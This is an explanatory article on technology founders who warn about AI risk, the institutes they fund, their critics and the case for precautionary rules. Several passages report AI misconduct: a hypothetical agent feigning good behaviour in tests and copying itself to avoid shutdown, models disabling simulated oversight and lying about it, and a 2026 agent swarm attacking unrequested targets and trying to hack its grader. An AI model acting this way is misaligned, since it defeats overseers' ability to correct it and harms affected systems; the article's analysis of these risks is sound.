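# Technology Founders Who Call for Caution on AI, and Their Critics

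## Which founders and institutes call for caution on AI?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing for slower development of AI. Within nine hours, the leaders of three rival companies had endorsed the idea. That night David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. If they did not, Sacks wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to make regulation serve the industry instead of the public.

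Technology founders have warned about new technologies since at least 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* that such technologies might make humans an endangered species. Some later founders have funded institutes to study the danger. Others founded the companies that now build the most advanced AI, and a few have done both. They disagree about how large the danger is and what to do about it. Their critics disagree even more, since some think the founders exaggerate the danger and others think they are not nearly frightened enough.

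### What the warnings are about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that train them. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer a medical question and operate a computer. These models improve quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that four years ago models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and now they write most of the software at the big AI companies. Many of the warnings are about systems somewhat more capable than the current ones. Amodei uses the term "powerful AI", which *The Adolescence of Technology* defines as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with all the tools a remote worker has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.

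An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This includes a future where people survive but never regain control of their affairs. In the September essay, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People would recover from that disaster, so it would not be an existential catastrophe. Amodei claims that the scale of damage would keep growing from there if more powerful AI arrived without the necessary guardrails. Public argument about AI risk often confuses recoverable disasters with existential ones, so readers have to check which kind a founder is predicting.

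Precautionary governance means setting up rules and institutions to prevent a serious harm before there is proof that it will occur. Medicines regulation works roughly this way, since a company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. Part of the appeal for AI is that political institutions may react too slowly once a danger appears. Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the slow-speaking walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and fears that they will still be preparing to act when the danger arrives.

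The usual account of how an AI system could escape human control starts with training. Developers reward outputs that score well on some measure rather than writing out a model's goals line by line, and the measure only approximates what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Now suppose that a far more capable agent has picked up a goal its developers never intended, and that it can tell when they are testing it. Correction or shutdown would keep it from the goal, so it has a reason to behave well in tests and to copy itself to other machines. If its owners have also given it internet access, cloud computers and permission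 to run code, it has the means. By the time anyone notices, regaining control may be extremely difficult or impossible. This scenario requires the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives the machine the opportunity, all at once, but it does not require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone.

Experts disagree about how likely that combination is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, records views ranging from researchers who find human extinction plausible to others who think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch problems in time. Its assessment of the systems that existed then was fairly calm. Models had switched off simulated oversight in laboratory tests and then made false statements about it, but they reliably failed on longer tasks. That assessment became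 partly outdated in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them, but he concedes that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The incident supports the claim that capable agents can pursue something their developers did not intend, but the predicted catastrophe remains as speculative as before. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, still found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios and treated this as a reason to keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible.

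### Who calls for caution

The people who issue these warnings get their money and standing from different sources, so a criticism that damages one may not apply to another at all.

The first group is donor-founders, who made a fortune founding a technology company and use it to fund work on AI risk. Jaan Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype, the internet telephone service. Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. He and Cari Tuna supply most of the money for Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the cryptocurrency network, and has given to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. None of them runs an AI company, so it is harder to accuse them of wanting rules that would hold back their rivals. The more natural complaint is that they buy influence over public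 policy. Two of them have also had ties to the AI industry. Tallinn used to sit on the board of the AI company DeepMind as an investor director, and both he and Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic.

Lab founders are a different matter, because they founded companies that themselves train frontier models:

- Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and is its chief executive.
- Dario Amodei was a vice president at OpenAI, left, and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.
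- Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Hassabis is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.
- Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and is now chief executive of Microsoft AI.
- Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, fell out with it, and started a competitor, xAI. It is now SpaceXAI, a part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

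A promise to slow down means more from someone who can carry it out. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Google's Gemini models, and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. When Hassabis supported Amodei's essay a month later, he was therefore a highly respected scientist who no longer ran the laboratory from day to day.

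The lab founders also differ on the danger itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at more than 10%. Suleyman called that estimate "not really a helpful frame" in an interview with Herrera (2026) for *Microsoft AI chief*, but also urged the companies to disclose to responsible outsiders how capable their models are. By December, Suleyman was saying that "there is no path forward without regulation", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Musk's record is harder to read. Berkowitz says Musk stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, yet Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause, and launched xAI the same year.

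Sacks's charge of regulatory capture applies mainly to lab founders, who would have to live under the rules they ask for but whose companies can afford to comply. They also face the simpler complaint that they could just stop. ABC News noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that they are competing with one another, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both been heading for possibly record-breaking stock market listings. OpenAI has since said that it will not go public this year. On the other hand, lab founders see unreleased models that no outsider sees. Their financial interest is a good reason to check what they say about those models, but it does not make what they say false.

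Leaders of risk institutes, the non-profits and university centres that study or campaign on existential risk, also call for caution. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded and leads the Future of Life Institute. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the book *Superintelligence* and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the university closed in 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. None of these people owes a career to selling AI, but they depend on donors. Critics who say that talk of existential risk crowds out other problems direct that complaint at them more than at anyone else, because their institutes exist to address that risk.

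Several people belong in two of these groups. Musk is a lab founder who has also given money to the Future of Life Institute, and Hendrycks has advised xAI. Tallinn is the clearest case. According to the Future of Life Institute's profile page, *Jaan Tallinn*, he co-founded both that institute and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sits on the board of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, and serves on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. One donor therefore helps govern the institutes that Tegmark and Hendrycks lead. These ties are not secret, and charities often put donors on their boards, but statements from two of these institutes are not quite two independent opinions.

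### Who objects, and to what

Marc Andreessen and David Sacks want AI development to go faster. They argue that rules against speculative dangers would hold back a valuable technology, entrench the largest companies and let China catch up. Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks founded the business software company Yammer, served as the White House's "AI and crypto czar", and co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

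Andreessen's best-known argument is that AI is just mathematics, so "restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*, reports Amodei's answer: "Isn't your brain just math?" This is a fair reply to the slogan, since something can be describable in equations and still be dangerous. But it doesn't address the more practical worry that a government can hardly limit what people do with software and chips without closely monitoring both. Andreessen has called AI regulation "the foundation of a new totalitarianism". Sacks makes a narrower argument, telling CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic". The two sides disagree less about China than it seems. As Berkowitz notes, Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only as much as their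 lead over Chinese companies allows. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how long that lead is.

Other critics, researchers who put present harms first, argue that talk of extinction draws attention, money and legislation away from the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Meredith Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute and is president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. These researchers distrust the founders' warnings as much as Andreessen does, but unlike him, they want more legal constraints on AI companies soon.

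Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who together wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), also criticize the founders as too timid. They argue that a slower race would still end with a superhuman system that nobody can control, so governments must together forbid anyone to build one. Amodei, by contrast, says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thinks that a slowdown made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. In his view, it would have been like studying human psychology by running experiments on bacteria.

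Amodei has in turn warned against "doomerism" and complained of people who called for extreme actions "without having the evidence that would justify them". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, answered that Amodei was using the term as a slur. Their exchange suggests that there is no single "AI safety lobby" with an agreed programme.

The advocates also do not speak for technology founders as a class. Taylor (2026) reported in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that almost all of the first 13 members named to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in March 2026 were current or former chief executives of technology companies. At least ten had founded a company, among them Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. None of the donor-founders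 or lab founders described above was on the list. A seat on the council does not prove that a member opposes rules on AI, but Huang said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Andreessen's firm has invested in both OpenAI and xAI, whose founders Altman and Musk were among those who sided with Amodei on 12 September.

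## How did founders come to fund research on AI risk?

In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, gave the first famous warning from a technology founder. He asked researchers to give up some of their work entirely, and he offered no funding. Later founders who gave warnings mostly paid for more research instead, and several also invested in companies that build AI.

### Bill Joy asks for some research to stop

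Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, wrote that his unease began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil was predicting that people would turn into robots or merge with them. Joy had always thought of that as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, and he estimated that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful, enough to make an intelligent robot possible. He also worried about genetic engineering and about nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule. All three technologies could produce things that copy themselves, so a single robot or engineered germ could become many, unlike a bomb, which goes off only once. Making them would not require rare materials or a large factory, so a small group might do the kind of damage that used to take a state.

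Joy thought the only way out was "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies or pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Spreading into space would leave most people behind and might take the problem along, and he thought defences would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, followed by the 1972 treaty against them. He admitted that technologies with a commercial market would be much harder to police. Inspectors would have to check laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, companies would need new protection for their trade secrets, and scientists would need something like a Hippocratic oath and the courage to blow the whistle.

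The biological weapons example is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years, and the treaty had no inspectors to catch it. The countries that complied gave up weapons but continued biological research, so the treaty is not a precedent for the limits on knowledge itself that Joy was asking for.

According to Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), reactions to the essay arrived within hours, and the London *Times* reported comparisons with Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. The magazine was describing the response to its own cover story and may have exaggerated it. But it printed letters from two Nobel laureates who shared Joy's worry, and from Scott McNealy, Sun's chief executive, who suggested that people might need to spend more time on the subject. Gregory Stock, who directed a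 programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, was scathing. He wrote that people would never agree to forgo advanced technology before a disaster, so the only way to delay it seriously would be an intrusive totalitarian system covering the whole world. Andreessen's complaint that AI regulation leads to totalitarianism is therefore about as old as the warnings.

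Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, objected that Joy had looked only at the technology and ignored society. In the 1950s enthusiasts expected a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. By 2000 similar forces were slowing genetically modified crops. Brown and Duguid, who both worked with Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, also thought that worries about robots were premature because robots could not learn in any significant way. That objection is much weaker now that all the leading AI systems learn from data. Their point about society has held up better, but it only partly answers Joy because, as they acknowledged, society responds to a danger after somebody has raised the alarm.

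Others rejected relinquishment outright. "I don't buy it," wrote Michael Dertouzos, the head of MIT's computer science laboratory, in MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000). He argued that nobody can foresee what an invention will do. For example, the agency that paid for the Arpanet, the ancestor of the internet, had wanted to avoid buying expensive computers for its contractors. He preferred to wait and see whether the dangers were more than imaginary. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, considered the technologies inevitable and wanted ethical guidelines and oversight. In a letter to Wired, though, he described his disagreement with Joy as one about the "granularity of relinquishment", or how narrowly to define what people should give up.

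Joy wanted the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take up the subject, and its executive officer wrote to the magazine that the Academy planned to do so. Joy founded no institute and later became a venture capitalist.

### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute

In the same year, the young Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Atlanta. According to the New Statesman (2025), the founders wanted to create a transhuman AI themselves, the opposite of the institute's present aim. Within a few years Yudkowsky concluded that such a machine would probably be lethal unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem.

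Its most important early backer was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal. According to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, Thiel put up $100,000 in February 2006 to match other people's gifts, provided half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007, and gave more than $1.6 million in total through his foundation. Thiel believed that a "singularity", the point at which machines start improving themselves faster than people can follow, was desirable as well as important, so he was not giving simply out of fear. The same small circle then included people who dreaded superhuman AI, people who were eager for it, and quite a few who felt both. Thiel later turned against the movement.

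At an event for wealthy people in Silicon Valley in December 2010, Thiel offered to match their gifts to eight "breakthrough" groups, up to $1,000 per group from each guest. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* lists the Singularity Institute alongside groups with unusual aims, including the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build floating cities, and the SENS Foundation, which works on ageing. The sums were small. When the Singularity Institute (2011) ran a matching drive the next summer, about twenty backers together put up $125,000. They included Luke Nosek, another PayPal founder, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

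### Jaan Tallinn lends his name

Tallinn ran a computer games company in Estonia in the 1990s, then became a founding engineer of the file-sharing program Kazaa and of Skype. He told the physicist Steve Hsu in 2026 that he was still at Skype when he came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008. The essays, about a thousand in all, were scattered through a blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Tallinn wrote software to put them in order and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. When he realised that Yudkowsky could write faster than he could read, he sent him a cold email. They met in 2009, and Tallinn came away convinced that AI risk would be the most important topic in the world.

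The argument that persuaded Jaan Tallinn was recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good had described it in 1965. In Effective Altruism Global's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, Tallinn said he had looked for bugs in the argument, as he would in a program, and failed to find any. He also said his career had given him a "brand" that he could attach to arguments he believed were true but that people would not take seriously from "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute".

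In the summer of 2011 Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who said that he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, wrote that he had heard the idea before, but never from anyone with "their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business". Price introduced Tallinn to the cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society who had written a book on humanity's chances of surviving the century. The three decided to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which the Associated Press reported in November 2012 in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*.

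This proves little, since helping to build Skype does not qualify anyone to forecast machine intelligence, and Price claimed no great expertise either. He said he had not seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn had been in the taxi, but he saw no good grounds for confidence that people would come through the arrival of superhuman machines in reasonable shape. He had a sensible reason for wanting a university involved. He told the University of Cambridge that the ideas sounded like science fiction, and that it would be a further danger if this kept serious researchers away from a real one. Cambridge could give the subject "academic respectability". Ordinary academic funders did follow. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which has no stake in AI, paid for some of the centre's work, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price*.

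In March 2014 Tallinn helped found a second organisation, the Future of Life Institute, near Boston. Longterm Wiki names the other founders as Max Tegmark, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a researcher who later worked at DeepMind.

Tallinn gave experimentally at first, handing seed money to promising people and increasing it if they stuck around and got things done. By 2018 he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects this way. Around 2017 he decided to speed up, half-joking that money might become meaningless once human-level AI arrived, so there was no point in dying rich. He first worked through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university groups, and since 2019 mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where several advisers score applications and a computer program uses their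 scores to divide the money. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* records a $500,000 grant from the fund to the institute, so Tallinn's money helped to pay for an organisation he had co-founded.

Governments also began to ask for his advice. The Future of Life Institute lists him as a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and of an academic advisory board to the President of Estonia, in addition to the United Nations' AI advisory body.

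### Elon Musk, the governors and Mark Zuckerberg

Musk read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and tweeted that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015, days after attending a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico, he pledged the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute's *Finances* describes the result as the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety.

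Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million. Some were studying the problem Yudkowsky had written about. Researchers at Berkeley and Oxford, for instance, wanted machines to learn what people prefer by watching how they behave. Other grants funded work on making AI systems explain their decisions, on AI's effect on the economy, and on keeping weapons under meaningful human control. The largest grant, of $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. The programme was broader than the doomsday publicity suggested, and it gave academics who had never heard of the Singularity Institute a reason to work on safety.

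Musk then took the case to politicians. On 15 July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island that AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He argued that regulation normally comes after people have died, and that with AI this would be too late. He suggested that the government start by setting up a body to learn about the technology and write rules once it understood it. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, said he was surprised to hear a request for regulation before anybody knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk replied in part that he had seen the most advanced AI, a claim his audience had no way to check, and that people should be very concerned about it.

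Eight days later Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, took a question about Musk's warning during a live video. He said that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called it "pretty irresponsible". He argued that AI would soon prevent car crashes and help doctors to diagnose disease, so slowing it down would lead to deaths. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Zuckerberg's examples did not show that much more capable AI would be safe, but Musk had not told the governors how a catastrophe would come about either.

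Musk's later gifts to this cause were modest by his standards. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) reported that his foundation sent another $4 million to the Future of Life Institute, less than 0.1% of the sum in the headline.

### Moskovitz, Buterin and the larger money

The biggest regular donors started out as doubters. Moskovitz and Tuna gave through an organisation led by Holden Karnofsky, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had argued at length with Tallinn about the Singularity Institute. In their exchange, published by GiveWell (2011), Karnofsky expected people working with computers to outdo unaided people long before any computer did so alone. Those people might use the new tools to understand intelligence itself, which would make the institute's work, done with the tools of 2011, irrelevant. Tallinn granted that this was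 possible but asked how much it should lower the probability of a sudden takeoff. The next year Karnofsky publicly recommended against giving to the institute.

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the danger and said so in a long essay. Open Philanthropy, as the organisation was by then called, had already added about $1.2 million to Musk's programme. It went on to give $5.6 million to start a centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, $30 million to OpenAI and $55 million to a policy institute at Georgetown University in Washington. It also supported the institute that Karnofsky had turned down. Karnofsky had studied the case closely and had begun by disagreeing with it, so his change of mind is some evidence that the arguments were winning people over, and not just the famous names attached to them. But he moved in the same circle as the people he was assessing,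 and he still found plenty to criticise in the institute's research.

The makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Vitalik Buterin a vast quantity of it unasked. In May 2021, as the price soared, he gave most of it away, including a share to the Future of Life Institute. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, from a conservative watchdog group, values that share at $665.8 million. That figure reflects token prices in a volatile market and shouldn't be treated as cash, but even a fraction of it would have been far more than everything the institute had received before.

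The gift had no conditions, and much of it became an endowment, so the institute could almost stop fundraising. InfluenceWatch reports 2023 income of only $624,714, of which one person gave $600,000. The institute's 2024 tax filing shows revenue of $21.3 million, nearly all of it classed as contributions. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* attributes all but about $85,000 of that revenue to the endowment.

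Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly seemed likely to become a donor on the same scale. Within months of its launch in February 2022, his foundation had promised more than $130 million to AI safety and other causes. FTX went bankrupt that November, the foundation's staff resigned, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Many researchers lost grants they had been counting on.

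### How the worry helped to create AI companies

The same people also funded the development of AI. In 2010, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, approached Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference, which was run by people who feared superhuman AI. His venture fund became one of the first investors in DeepMind, which grew into one of the strongest laboratories trying to build superhuman AI. Tallinn and Musk also bought stakes, and Musk later explained that he had wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

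Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 alarmed Musk, who did not trust Google with such a powerful technology. In a May 2015 email that became public years later in a lawsuit, Altman told him that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that somebody other than Google should do it first. In December 2015 they and several others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI says it received much less than that, with under $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Fortune (2020) describes the laboratory as a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind and names Tallinn, along with Musk, as an early backer. Open Philanthropy's $30 million followed in 2017 and came with a board seat for Karnofsky.

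Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left around the end of 2020, partly because they wanted a company that put more weight on safety, and founded Anthropic. In May 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million and included Moskovitz. A year later Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million.

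Tallinn said in 2018 that he supported "almost entirely nonprofits", because an organisation that aims both to do good and to make a profit will not be great at either. He made an exception for AI companies, and has been frank about how things turned out. He told Hsu that Hassabis once planned to build up a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make the technology safe. The plan stopped working when OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because people and ideas moved between the companies and none of them could stay far ahead. Two of those rivals were founded by people who thought the existing leaders were not careful enough. Without rivals, Google might have taken its time, or it might have raced ahead anyway.

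### What each side gained

The founders gave the institutes introductions, as well as money that few public research councils would have given them in 2006 or even 2012. With support from Musk and Tallinn, a physicist at MIT could bring the heads of rival AI companies to one conference, which he could not easily have done alone. By 2018, Tallinn thought his own circle had made it possible to discuss AI safety in public without embarrassment, though unemployment was still the weirdest topic permitted in "respectable" company.

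The founders got a detailed theory of what was at stake from people who had time to write about it at length, and they got professors who would sign the same letters. Those who ran AI companies also benefited in another way. Tallinn told Hsu that a leader who takes extinction seriously looks more legitimate to talented engineers who also take it seriously. He suspected that Zuckerberg paid billions to attract researchers partly because he lacked that advantage. Tallinn still believed that many of the company leaders were sincere, but he admitted that this advantage gives outsiders a reason to wonder whether they are.

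The table lists the main gifts of known size. Tallinn's figure for 2024 comes from his own yearly overview. He had pledged to give at least the value of 20,000 ether, the currency of Buterin's Ethereum network, at the year's lowest price. That came to $42 million, and he gave more.

| Donor | Recipient | Year | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | from 2006 | over $1.6 million | General support, partly as matching funds |
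| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $10 million | Research grants on AI safety |
| Elon Musk | OpenAI | from 2015 | under $45 million | Non-profit AI laboratory |
| Moskovitz and Tuna, through Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | General support over three years |
| Moskovitz and Tuna, through Open Philanthropy | Georgetown University | 2019 | $55 million | Policy research on AI and security |
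| Musk Foundation | Future of Life Institute | 2021 | $4 million | Not stated |
| Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute | 2021 | $665.8 million in tokens, at market value | Unconditional; endowment and grants |
| Jaan Tallinn | Many, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $51 million | Grants on existential risk |
| Moskovitz and Tuna, through Open Philanthropy | Technical researchers | 2025 | about $40 million planned | Open call for AI safety research |

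By late 2025, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had given away more than $4 billion, most of it to other causes, such as global health. In the spring of 2026, Tallinn estimated that the world was spending less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, even by the most generous definition, compared with roughly $1 trillion on building AI infrastructure.

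## Why act before the danger is proven?

Governments usually regulate a product after it has hurt people. Cars had killed Americans for decades before the federal government made manufacturers fit seat belts, and hardly anybody thinks that motoring should have waited for the rule. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, wants roughly the same order for AI. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026), he argues that people should be free to innovate without asking permission, and that regulators should be saved for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". He also praises Amodei's respect for evidence. But Joy, Musk and Amodei have all asked for action against harms that nobody has yet seen, and they need to justify that request.

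The advocates have offered four reasons to act before the danger is proven. These rest on different facts and don't all support the same policy, though people tend to treat them as one.

### Four reasons not to wait

The oldest reason is that some failures teach nobody anything. Societies normally handle danger by trial and error: a boiler explodes, engineers find out why, and the next boiler is safer. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom pointed out that this cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn. With AI, the irreversible step would be losing control to a system that could counter every attempt to switch it off. The obvious comeback, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", is that people will have several chances to step in along the way.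 (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not a neutral verdict.)

In January 2026 Amodei gave a reason why the checkpoints might reveal nothing. Training could leave a vast number of hidden faults in a model, and he expects such faults to be especially likely as systems become more powerful than people, because they then gain many more ways to act, including ways to hide what they are doing. Developers would have run all their earlier tests on models that were not yet capable of the behavior being tested for. This account of how faults develop is plausible, but the failures of 2026 count somewhat against it, because people noticed them well before any catastrophe.

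Institutions are also slow to build, so a government that waited for proof of danger would only start building them at about the time it needed them. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs were dropped. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and the negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft barely covered. Amodei makes the same complaint about Congress, which can take several years to act. In that time, he says, AI could go from an "amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses", his phrase for powerful AI running in millions of copies.

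The European example also shows that legislators who start early may write rules for the wrong thing. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Nobody knows what a technology will do while it is young, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. Amodei takes the dilemma seriously because his own company has faced it. Anthropic wrote itself safety requirements for future models, and he says that with a fixed list like this, companies can easily spend 95% of their effort on nearly worthless requirements and leave out some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite such a policy fairly quickly, but a legislature takes longer to change a law.

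The argument from competition is more about who has to act than about when. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, compares the AI companies to players in the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both be better off slowing down together than racing, but if either slows alone, it loses the market to the other. Each therefore does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that described every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Amodei's company has likewise argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

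That is a good reason for rules that bind everybody, though the puzzle may make the problem look harder than it is. If a company's first choice is for everyone to slow down, as several founders now say, it has no wish to cheat. It only needs assurance that its rivals are slowing too, which inspectors could provide. A company that would race ahead while the others slow would have to be restrained by a law with a penalty. Anton Leicht allows for both kinds of company in an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) says the industry would first have to agree on a proper pace and how to check it, and the government would then have to write the agreement into law so that nobody defects.

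Finally, the builders say they can see what is coming before the public can. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024, people at the AI companies looked at the trend and expected something like nuclear weapons or the industrial revolution, while people who looked only at the products saw another consumer app. Some evidence supports this claim to foresight. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, wrote in November 2025 that sixty years had produced "exactly zero instances" of machines improving themselves as I. J. Good predicted, and that readers should therefore become more sceptical. This was weak evidence, since for most of that time no machine could have managed it. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the loop of self-improvement had already started at Anthropic. By June 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who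 are not builders, reported in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they had found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, though they thought its effect on the overall pace was less clear.

The builders were right about the direction, and the sceptic's view was out of date within a year, but that doesn't mean builders should decide what to do about it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Knowing what a model can do is also a different skill from knowing how a society should respond. The public needs a way to check the builders' claims that doesn't rely on trusting their word about what they have seen.

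### A worked example

All four arguments are about whether an early measure is worth its price. In the simplest version, acting pays if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm if nobody acts, r is the share of that risk which the measure removes, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost of acting.

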